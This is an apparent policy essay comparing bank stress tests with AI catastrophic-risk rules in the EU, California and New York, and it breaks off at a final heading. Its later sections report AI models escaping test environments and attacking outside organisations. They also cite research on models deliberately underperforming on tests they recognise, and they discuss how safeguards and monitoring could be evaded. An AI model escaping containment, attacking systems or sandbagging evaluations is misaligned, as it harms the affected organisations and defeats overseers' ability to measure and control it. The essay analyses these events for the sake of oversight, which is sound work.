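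Acharya and colleagues ranked the banks by their losses in the stress test and again by their losses in the market estimate. In the table, 1 would mean that the two rankings are identical, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

| Test | Projected losses | Projected losses minus income |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2009 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| United States, 2012 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| United States, 2013 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
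| Europe, 2010 | 0.83 | −0.30 |
| Europe, 2011 | 0.76 | −0.48 |

The results in the first column partly reflect bank size, because any method will project larger losses for a big bank than for a small one. Still, Acharya and colleagues report that both kinds of estimate also matched actual losses well in later periods of stress. The second column suggests that income projections deserve as much scrutiny as loss projections. In Europe, subtracting projected income from projected losses tended to make the banks with the largest market losses look the safest.

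Acharya and colleagues mostly blame the next step, in which supervisors divide the remaining capital by risk-weighted assets. For 53 banks in the 2011 European test, they calculated a total shortfall of €1.2bn using risk-weighted assets and €390bn using total assets. The second figure depends on the required capital ratio, so the rankings are better evidence. Shortfalls based on total assets ranked the banks in roughly the same order as the market estimate, while those based on risk-weighted assets nearly reversed it. The published version of the study adds that banks with the highest risk-weighted ratios did no better than the rest when the European debt crisis worsened in 2011 (Acharya and colleagues 2014).

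Risk weights can also mislead when they come from a bank's own models. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite research by Behn and co-authors on German banks that switched to such models. Loans made under the new system had lower risk weights than other loans but higher losses.

Acharya and Steffen applied the market estimate to the 2014 European test and found a shortfall of €450bn, against an official figure of €20bn for the same banks. French banks accounted for €189bn of the market estimate and none of the official one. No large French bank has failed since, but Europe has not had the lasting crash that the estimate assumes, so nobody can check that projection either. Acharya and colleagues recommend using several capital ratios together, including one based on total assets. The United States instead dropped the leverage minimum, which is based on total assets, from its test in 2020.

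### Do the results surprise investors?

To see whether investors learn anything new from a stress test's results, researchers measure abnormal returns, the part of a share's price movement that the wider market doesn't explain.

Morgan, Peristiani and Savino studied the 2009 American test in *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014). They found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which of the 19 banks would need capital, but not how much. Banks with larger shortfalls than investors expected had worse abnormal returns, so the published estimates gave investors new information. This is evidence that government guarantees alone did not restore confidence that spring, though they may still have been the main cause.

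Later tests also moved prices. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner found larger abnormal returns, positive or negative, and heavier trading around many of the Federal Reserve's announcements. They also found that the tests revealed more about riskier and more indebted banks. Petrella and Resti found that the detailed results of the 2011 European test were useful to investors in 51 listed banks, even though the test had passed several banks that soon failed. In its 2025 proposal on disclosure, the Federal Reserve cited nine studies of market reactions, the most recent from 2024.

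But a price movement doesn't show what investors learned. Niepmann and Stebunovs found that after the 2016 European results, the more a bank's model changes had reduced its projected losses, the more its share price and the cost of insuring its debt against default rose. If investors had thought the banks were safer, the insurance cost should have fallen. Investors seem to have expected lower capital requirements, which would mean bigger dividends for shareholders and less capital to protect lenders.

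Camara and colleagues instead studied how banks' share prices responded to 949 surprises in official figures on growth, inflation and unemployment. When a surprise raised a bank's predicted losses by 1% of its CET1 capital, the bank's share price fell by about 0.3% relative to the market. Investors' beliefs about which banks were sensitive to which figures were evidently similar to the stress test's results. Investors may have learned this from the test or already known it.

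### How predictable the results are

In 2016, Glasserman and Tangirala studied whether one year's Federal Reserve stress test results could be used to predict the next year's. According to Niepmann and Stebunovs, Glasserman and Tangirala found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated. Banks' rankings by projected loss were also similar across different scenarios in the same year. Glasserman and Tangirala recommended more varied scenarios, so that the same banks would not always have the largest losses.

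Some of this stability is reasonable, since in almost any recession a credit card lender should lose more than a bank that mainly holds securities for other people. The similarity across scenarios is more worrying, because a second scenario that ranks the banks in the same order as the first reveals little about hidden weaknesses.

Gallardo and co-authors found that as stress test results became more stable, banks could estimate them more precisely, and the more sophisticated banks kept their capital closer to the minimum. This is some evidence for Barr's fear that a more predictable test would lead banks to voluntarily hold less capital above the minimum.

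Yet banks complain that the test is too unpredictable. A bank's requirement can change even when its place in the ranking stays the same. The Federal Reserve calculated in April 2025 that the average bank's stress capital buffer had changed by 0.65 percentage points a year between 2020 and 2024. The average was 0.37 points for the eight largest US banks and 1.02 points for the next group. A change of 1.02 points would alter the example bank's requirement by about $1bn.

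In the same analysis, averaging two years of results would have reduced the average change by an estimated 17%, from 0.65 to 0.54 points. The estimated reduction was 43% for the eight largest banks but very small for banks that take the test every other year. These figures are below the 50% reduction that the Federal Reserve now expects from its final rules of September 2026, though those rules also change other parts of the test.

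### Lending and risk-taking at tested banks

A bank that needs more capital against risky loans may make fewer of them. *Lending implications of U.S. bank stress tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) compared American banks that took the tests with banks that did not. The tested banks reduced their lending, particularly to riskier borrowers. The study found no support for the theory that tested banks would take more risk because they expected the government to rescue them.

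The tested banks were also the largest, and they faced other new rules in the same years, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of the tests. *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés and co-authors, 2020) isolates that effect better by looking at which banks the tests affected most. These banks moved their small-business lending from riskier areas to safer ones and charged higher interest on small loans. In risky areas, they mostly cut lending where they had no branches and mostly raised interest rates where they had branches and presumably knew the borrowers better.

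Total lending to small businesses did not fall, because smaller banks that took no stress test appear to have filled the gap. This is good for borrowers, but the effect on financial stability is ambiguous. Some of the risk has moved to banks that are not tested, though a small bank's failure does less damage than a large one's. Credit can also leave the banking system. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani et al., 2021) found that when US banks were short of capital, they kept less of the corporate loans they arranged, and nonbank lenders took up the difference. The study covers capital requirements in general, so it doesn't show how much of the shift the stress tests caused.

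The tests are partly meant to reduce risky lending at the largest banks. The more serious worry is that good borrowers will be turned away and won't find another lender. Against this, the Federal Reserve cites eight studies for the general claim that banks with strong capital buffers can absorb shocks and keep lending in bad times. A study that covers only calm years will therefore capture the harm to borrowers but miss much of the benefit.

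It is also unclear which part of a stress test changes banks' behaviour. According to the Federal Reserve's 2025 proposal, Kok and co-authors (2023) attribute the European test's effect on risk-taking more to supervisors' scrutiny than to the publication of results. If that is right, a supervisor could stop using the test to set capital requirements and still keep much of the benefit.

### Benefits against costs

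Economists have estimated the costs and benefits of bank capital in general. Firestone, Lorenc and Ranish (2017), at the Federal Reserve, put the best tier 1 capital ratio for US banks between 13% and 26%. That wide range shows how uncertain such estimates are. They also don't isolate the value of stress tests, which mainly affect how capital requirements differ between banks.

Regulators have done little to fill the gap. The Federal Reserve's April 2025 analysis measured how averaging would affect the level and volatility of capital buffers, but described most other costs and benefits only in words. In a 2024 review of 22 major capital and liquidity rules, GAO found that US regulators did not always quantify benefits and costs or consider alternatives. Turk argues in *Stress Testing the Banking Agencies* that the cases for and against the tests are both incomplete. He thinks critics overstate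 the burden on banks, but he also thinks the tests have surprisingly little to do with the risks to the financial system that they were meant to address.

The Federal Reserve defends the stress tests by citing the rise in the tested banks' common equity since 2009, which it now puts at over $1 trillion. The tests deserve only some of the credit, because international rules also raised capital requirements over the same period.

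A regulator can reasonably defend the tests without a full estimate. Suppose a severe banking crisis would cost the economy $5 trillion, and the tests cost $5 billion a year in paperwork and lost lending. The tests would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of a crisis by a tenth of a percentage point, from 4% to 3.9% for example. No country's history is long enough for anyone to detect a change that small, so a regulator who waited for statistical proof would never adopt the tests, even if they were worth having.

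This argument is not enough to justify stress tests, because it would justify almost any rule that costs little compared with a crisis. The tests also have to be better than alternatives such as the fixed buffer that Barr proposed for most banks, which depends on whether the tests can distinguish riskier banks from safer ones. The 2014 European results suggest that they can, at least in ordinary conditions. But Niepmann and Stebunovs' results suggest that banks will make those differences harder to see if they control the models.

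## Scenario requirements that AI developers already face

European banks run the official scenario through their own models, and Niepmann and Stebunovs found signs that the banks adjusted those models to reduce their projected losses. AI developers control far more of the tests they face. By late 2026 the EU, California and New York had passed laws that make the largest developers assess catastrophic risks, but under these laws the developers write the scenarios and set the pass marks themselves.

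Each of these laws can be compared with a stress test on four parts, though none of them is one: the scenario, the loss model, the hurdle and the consequence. "Loss model" here means the part of the test that turns a scenario into an amount of harm, since "model" alone could be confused with AI companies' products.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms the models could cause. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

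Every signatory must study four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also look for other risks. For each risk it promises to "develop appropriate systemic risk scenarios", but the code doesn't specify how many scenarios are enough or how severe they should be. It is as if the Federal Reserve told banks to study unemployment and house prices but let each bank choose the numbers. Two developers could study very different disasters under the same heading, so outsiders could not compare the results.

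The code is more specific about theft. A developer must name the attackers that its security is meant to stop, including outside hackers who don't work for a government. The code assumes that these hackers are about as capable as ten experienced professionals, spend several months and up to €1m on the attack, and have their own hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. Every signatory has to plan for this attacker, much as every large US bank has to plan for 10% unemployment. A developer is exempt if its model is less capable than one that anybody can download. If AI makes hacking cheaper, €1m will buy a stronger attack, so the description will need updating, as did the default model that OFHEO left unchanged for years.

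For the loss model, the developer first tests what its AI model can do. It then works out how each scenario could unfold and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that these steps affect one another, so the risk modelling should influence which tests the developer runs.

Suppose a developer studies a scenario in which someone with basic training in biology uses its model to make a dangerous virus. The developer might measure how much further novices get with the model's help, then estimate that an outbreak has a yearly probability of 0.1–1% and would cost €1bn–10bn. The expected damage is then between €1m and €100m a year. The code allows a range like this or a label such as "moderate". Because the estimate includes a probability, the code is closer to the expected-value approach than to a stress test.

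Outsiders get some chance to check the results. Unless a model is similar to one already judged safe, the developer must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally cannot block them from publishing for more than 30 business days. It must also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for the model's safety would no longer hold. This resembles a reverse stress test, because it starts from a failure of the safety case and works back to the causes.

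### A hurdle that the developer sets

A signatory must divide each of the four required risks into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory then explains which tiers are acceptable and why, and adds a safety margin in case its tests have understated the model's abilities or someone gets around its safeguards.

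Signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and reassess the model, and restrict, withdraw or recall it if necessary. But the code doesn't set the hurdle, meaning the level of risk that counts as acceptable. One developer could comply by holding back any model that helps novices make a known pathogen, while another could comply by releasing the same model with a filter on its answers and judging the remaining risk acceptable.

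### The Commission's powers and their first use

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers of increasing strength, starting with requests for documents. Under *Article 93* (European Commission), the Commission can request safeguards if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

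The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20bn, the maximum is €600m. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, lists ignoring a request for safeguards or a recall among the grounds for a fine.

These penalties are heavy but not automatic. The Commission has to open a case, gather evidence and choose a response, and it can decide to do less at each stage. By contrast, a US bank whose capital falls into its buffer faces limits on dividends without anyone making a new decision.

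The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then it had a serious case to examine, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

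A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. It later asked for more detail on the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their risk assessments (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

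The code's list of required risks includes both loss of control and cyberattacks, but the AI Act may not cover these breaches, because it exempts research and they happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment at all. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The code covers development as well as release, but it is only a way of showing compliance with the Act, so it can't extend the Act's scope. If the exemption applies, the problem is one of timing, as it was at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed before its first supervisory test was due.

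Checking developers' claims is another weak point. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, says the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. Its signatories, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and other claims itself.

### California and New York

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires a large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500m, to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the developer must also comply with its framework. With each new model, it must publish a report that describes its risk assessments and whether the model reached any of the framework's risk thresholds.

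The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. This definition determines which risks developers must assess, but it doesn't limit how likely such an incident may be. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the duty as transparency about how developers define and assess their thresholds.

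An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have set a kind of hurdle by banning the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 much narrower and "very light-touch".

SB 53 clearly reaches further than the EU's Act in one respect, because it covers models that are still inside the company. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, though not the full text, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model.

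The consequence is a civil penalty, which the state's attorney general enforces, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). This gives developers an incentive to promise less, since they can be penalized for failing to deliver strong safeguards they promised, but not for keeping a weaker promise. The law doesn't forbid weak promises, but publication should discourage them, because customers, journalists and rival companies can see them.

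New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) puts it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and that the final version closely follows California's law. The maximum penalty is $1m per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a developer with $10bn in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while EU fines can reach 3%.

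New York could still add detail. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the law gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department also supervises banks, so it is familiar with stress tests. It might ask developers to describe their scenarios more fully, but a common pass mark would be a big change under a law that asks developers to follow frameworks they write themselves.

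Both state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### The companies' own thresholds

The laws rely on frameworks that the leading companies began publishing voluntarily in 2023. In a typical framework, the company lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each and promises certain safeguards once a model reaches it.

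The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing such a model. At the "Critical" threshold, where a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI promises safeguards during development too. A group of employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide under the oversight of a board committee. Google DeepMind's framework uses similar thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels.

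These thresholds measure how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, whereas the hurdle in a bank test measures what is left after the bank's defences have absorbed the shock. The closest equivalent to that hurdle would be a requirement that the safeguards still work after a specified attack, such as a month of attempts by skilled people to get round them. The EU code moves in this direction by calling for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", but it does not specify how much pressure they must withstand.

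A company can also change its own hurdle. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause the training or release of a model if its safeguards were inadequate for the model's abilities. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

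A company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals, so both policies are defensible. But the motive doesn't change the effect on the test. Suppose a recession would leave the example bank with a capital ratio of 4%, below the 4.5% hurdle. If the bank could lower the hurdle to 3.5%, it would pass without adding capital. The EU code and SB 53 both require developers to explain changes to their frameworks, which makes it harder to weaken them quietly, but neither prevents a developer from weakening them openly.

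### AI shocks in tests of banks

"AI stress test" can also mean a test of banks in which AI causes the shock. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests, to help firms prepare for market shocks triggered by automated systems. Neither regulator was then running such tests, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026). Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026) noted that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had told the lawmakers that an AI-specific stress test would be valuable.

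In April, the Bank's official reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable tools for understanding AI, but did not promise a separate AI stress test. Instead, the Bank was studying a range of economic outcomes from AI so that its existing tests would cover them. It was also adding AI scenarios to tests of banks' cyber defences and operations, and working with other countries to simulate whether AI trading agents might all buy or sell at once.

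One danger the Bank was watching was a crash in the price of AI-related assets, which would do more damage the more AI companies borrow. Suppose the example bank has lent $10bn to companies that build data centres. If 30% of those loans default and the bank loses 40% of each, it loses $1.2bn, a tenth of its capital. A supervisor needs to know this, but the calculation doesn't depend on how good the AI developers' safeguards are.

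Bank regulation could affect AI developers more directly through the UK's rules for critical third parties, the outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The committee wanted the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud companies under these rules by the end of 2026. The Treasury had not named any company when Breeden wrote in April. Even if it did, the rules would concern the failure or disruption of services that banks rely on, a much narrower risk than those in the EU code.

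### The missing hurdle

The rules differ most from a bank test in who decides each part:

| | Scenario | Loss model | Hurdle | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank stress test | Federal Reserve | Federal Reserve | Regulators | Automatic limits on payouts |
| EU code and AI Act | Developer, for four required risks | Developer, with some outside checks | Developer | Fine, restriction or recall, if the Commission acts |
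| California's SB 53 | Developer, for catastrophes the law defines | Developer | Developer | Civil penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developer | Developer | Developer | Penalty of up to $1m per violation |
| Company frameworks | Developer | Developer | Developer, who can change it | Developer's own promise |

The part of a stress test most often missing is a hurdle that the developer cannot set for itself. No law or code in the table sets a level of risk at which a developer must hold back a model. Scenarios shared across developers are nearly as rare, but the EU code at least lists four risks and describes one attacker in numbers, and California's law sets a minimum size for a catastrophe. Outside evaluators can check part of the loss model.

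The lack of a hurdle also makes consequences harder to impose. A bank supervisor can point out that a capital ratio of 4% is below the 4.5% hurdle, but to order a recall, the Commission would have to show that a particular model posed a serious risk, against a developer that knows the model better and has already declared it acceptable.

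## Whether a survival test could work for AI developers

A regulator could set the passing standard that AI developers lack, as supervisors do for banks, but it would first have to decide what a developer should be able to survive. It could test whether the company could pay for the damage from a specified disaster, or whether its safeguards would prevent that disaster. A rich company with weak safeguards might pass the financial test and fail the safety test.

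### Lessons others have drawn from bank tests

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on eight case studies of how other fields, including aviation, medicines and nuclear power, test for danger. In the case study on banks, Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia, considers the $700bn that Congress had already given the Treasury critical to the rigour of the 2009 stress test. Judge also wrote in *Stress Testing During a Pandemic* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) that even a well-run test can't fully capture the feedback loops of a real crisis.

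Microsoft groups bank stress tests with cybersecurity as fields where testing may serve more to reveal risks than to trigger enforcement. That fits the Bank of England's exploratory exercises well, but not the American test, whose result feeds directly into a bank's capital requirement. Microsoft also develops AI, so it has an interest in tests without penalties.

There is evidence that such tests can achieve very little. Van Loo's *Stress Testing Governance* examines the disaster exercises that US government agencies run on themselves. In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services had hundreds of officials role-play a pandemic in which 110 million Americans fell ill. The exercise exposed critical shortcomings, which Van Loo says agencies ignored. Officials had also simulated a hurricane hitting New Orleans months before Hurricane Katrina did. Van Loo argues that, to save face, agencies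 left to themselves often design exercises that hide their failures. An AI developer that writes its own scenarios has the same incentive.

Van Loo also distinguishes modelling a risk from testing an organisation, using the example of a heart patient. A blood test gives the doctor useful information, but a treadmill test shows how the heart copes under strain. Most thresholds in AI companies' frameworks resemble the blood test, since they measure what a model can do. A survival test would show what the company and its safeguards do when someone steals or misuses the model.

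### Could the developer pay?

Suppose a regulator specifies an accident in which a developer's AI agents disrupt hospitals and payment systems in several countries, and estimates that the developer would face $30bn of legal claims. The developer has $12bn in cash, $5bn that investors have promised and $3bn of insurance, or $20bn in all. If passing the test requires the developer to be able to pay every claim in full, it is $10bn short. It could raise the money, buy more insurance, or restrict its agents until the projected claims fall to $20bn.

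This is the closest AI equivalent of a bank test, because the loss and the resources are both measured in dollars. But the full $20bn may not be available after an accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says that existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure. If the developer's policy excludes them, its resources fall to $17bn and the shortfall rises to $13bn. The investors' promise should count only if they can't withdraw it after an accident. Allied Irish Banks passed in 2010 partly because the test counted capital that the bank had not yet raised.

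The $30bn depends on the law as well as the accident. If the accident does $100bn of damage and courts hold the developer responsible for 30% of it, a developer with $30bn passes the test, but the victims may never recover the other $70bn. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes making developers liable for certain catastrophes without proof of fault, up to a limit, and requiring them to insure against that liability. This would make the claims easier to predict, but the test would leave out any harm above the limit.

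Trout estimates that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20bn for one company. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each have paid that much themselves, while many AI start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt. Anthropic and OpenAI might have raised the money if an accident had not scared investors away. These companies' finances change so quickly that a regulator would need current accounts for each test.

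The nuclear industry offers a model for losses too large for insurers. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention on nuclear liability combines at least €700m of private insurance with €500m of national cover and €300m backed by a group of states. An AI version would have to be many times larger to cover $30bn. It would also need a clear definition of an "AI incident", or insurers and victims could argue for years over whether the policy applied.

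A more basic doubt is whether holding money would make developers more careful. Trout doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash at all times, because they believe that they are in a race for a far bigger prize. This is only an intuition, and Trout works for a company that insures AI risks. Trout would prefer a rule that led the major developers to form a specialised insurer, which would have its own money at stake when it checked their precautions.

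The doubt is strongest if the sum is fixed. A bank can reduce its stress capital buffer by holding safer assets, and evidence on small-business lending suggests banks respond to this incentive. A developer would have a similar incentive if better safeguards reduced its projected claims, but the regulator would then need to know how well the safeguards work.

### Would the safeguards hold?

A safety test could start with the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The regulator could give outside testers the budget and skills of the attacker described in the EU code, and measure how quickly the developer stops them. If limits on outgoing data would make copying the weights take 20 days, and staff find and remove the testers after five, the developer would pass with 15 days to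 spare.

A surge of misuse is harder to score. Suppose 1,000 people try to use a model for a serious crime, and the developer has three safeguards: training that makes the model refuse, a filter on its answers, and a system that blocks suspicious accounts. Each safeguard alone would stop 90% of the attempts. If they fail independently, the expected number of successes is

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

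If all three safeguards share one weakness, the same 100 attempts get past every one. The developer could report the same 90% success rate for each safeguard whether or not they share a weakness.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows how much the assumption of independence can matter. If five safety techniques each have a 1% chance of failure and fail independently, the chance that all five fail together is one in ten billion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

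Reliability engineers describe the overlap with a "beta factor", the share of each safeguard's failures that have a cause common to all of them. In a simple version, where m is the share of attempts that each safeguard misses and β is the beta factor, the chance that an attempt gets past three safeguards is approximately

βm + [(1 − β)m]³

With m at 10%, the expected number of successes in 1,000 attempts is:

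| Failures with a common cause (β) | Three safeguards | Four safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| 50% | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

If a tenth of the safeguards' failures have a common cause, adding a fourth safeguard hardly helps. Reducing that share to 1% would prevent almost nine of the 10.7 successes. If the test allowed no more than five successes, the developer would pass only if the share was below about 4%.

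Nobody has measured this share across all of a developer's safeguards. Researchers have begun to measure it only in narrow settings, such as seven defences around a single model, according to *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026). The overlap may be large when developers use AI models to check other AI models, because different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, according to research cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026).

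Testers can avoid estimating the overlap by sending every attempt through all three safeguards and counting the successes. If none of 1,000 attempts succeeds, and the attempts are a fair sample, the testers can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below three in 1,000. That might be good enough for minor fraud. For help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, a regulator might want to show that the rate is below one in a million, which would take about three million attempts without a success. Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what works, so three million test attempts might not represent what attackers would do.

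### Where AI developers resemble banks

Regulators set capital rules because a bank's failure hurts people who did not choose its risks, and a catastrophe caused by AI would also hurt such people. Trout argues that competition already rewards developers for fixing frequent, small failures, such as chatbots inventing facts, because customers notice them. Preventing a rare disaster attracts few customers. In a survey Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to be prioritized more. The share who chose "much more" was smaller when the survey's examples of safety research included more common problems, such as biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that companies particularly neglect catastrophic risks.

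Developers, like banks, know much more about their own risks than outsiders do. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out that companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and that this internal use is among the least regulated parts of the industry.

The leading developers also build similar systems, so a method that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. Mehta compares the developers to banks that own the same assets. If every developer faced the same scenario at the same time, a regulator could spot a common weakness that no company could see alone. Requiring every developer to pass the same test would also protect careful developers from losing customers to rivals that skipped the precautions.

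### Where the comparison breaks down

AI safety has no unit like capital. A bank that loses $1bn uses up $1bn of capital, whereas nobody knows how much testing or monitoring makes up for a given increase in a model's abilities. Mehta proposes a score called effective compute-at-risk:

score = C × A × R

The score is C × A × R, where C is the computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency. A measures how independently the model can act, and R measures how many users and systems it can affect, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher score would mean more safety testing, more audits and tighter limits on what the model can do. A model with a C of 100, an A of 0.8 and an R of 0.5 would score 40. If the developer persuaded the regulator that R was 0.25, the score would fall to 20 even though the model hadn't changed.

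Mehta expects this kind of gaming and suggests standard tables for A and R, with companies publishing both their own figure and the standard one. Mehta also sets a minimum R for very capable models, since otherwise a model in a sealed test environment would score almost zero. The minimum is sensible because OpenAI's models broke out of such an environment in 2026. But standard tables would only make the scores consistent. They wouldn't establish how much protection a score of 40 requires.

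A regulator of AI developers would also have little history to learn from. The Federal Reserve can base its scenario on the recessions since the Second World War, but AI has not yet caused a comparable disaster. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel among the industries it studies, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem unclear. Not knowing the likelihood is a bigger problem for an insurer, who needs a probability to set a price, than for a regulator, who can write a theft into the scenario without one. But the regulator still has to choose which dangers to include. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) favours reverse stress tests for AI agents because analysts can't list the dangerous scenarios in advance.

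AI also changes much faster than bank lending. Mehta puts AI's cycles at weeks to quarters, compared with several years for credit, so an annual test might cover a model the company has already replaced. The Fannie Mae stress test showed the risk of leaving a test unchanged. A regulator could instead require a new test whenever a developer releases a much more capable model or gives an existing one important new abilities. This would take a large staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same staffing problem for a proposed US framework. Under that framework, the federal evaluator could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline.

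Unlike a mortgage, an AI model might behave differently because a supervisor is examining it. Mehta cites research showing that advanced models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. A model that hid its abilities could make its developer look safe. One remedy is to assume that the model will not cooperate and test whether the other safeguards contain it. In the misuse example, the regulator would give no credit for the model's training to refuse, so the expected number of successful attempts would rise from one to ten, even if the other two safeguards failed independently. This makes the test stricter, but the result depends less on whether the model behaves normally while testers are watching.

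Bank capital can spare depositors any loss, but compensation after an engineered epidemic could not reverse the deaths. Trout accepts that no commercial insurer could cover human extinction, but argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction if the two have similar causes. A financial test can therefore only supplement a safety test, and for the worst harms the safety test has to come before release.

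The lack of a backstop could also make regulators lenient. In 2009 public money could fill a bank's capital shortfall, but money can't retrieve stolen model weights. If a regulator found a serious flaw in a model that thousands of companies relied on, announcing it could attract attackers, and recalling the model could disrupt those companies. Judge argued in 2020 that testing during a crisis is viable only if regulators have the tools to deal with bad news. For AI, such tools could include an older model for customers to switch to, a short confidential period for repairs, and a shutdown procedure that the developer has practised. Mehta proposes shutdown plans based on "living wills", in which large banks explain how the authorities could close them safely. These measures would help only if a test found the flaw before it caused a disaster.

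Mehta also considers the objection that ratios and buffers borrowed from banking could make AI regulation look rigorous without the conditions that make them work. Mehta replies that the scores are a first attempt at measurement, which pilot exercises would check and correct. That is a good reason to run pilots, but it also means that regulators should not yet use these scores to decide which models to block.

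### Tests for learning or for passing

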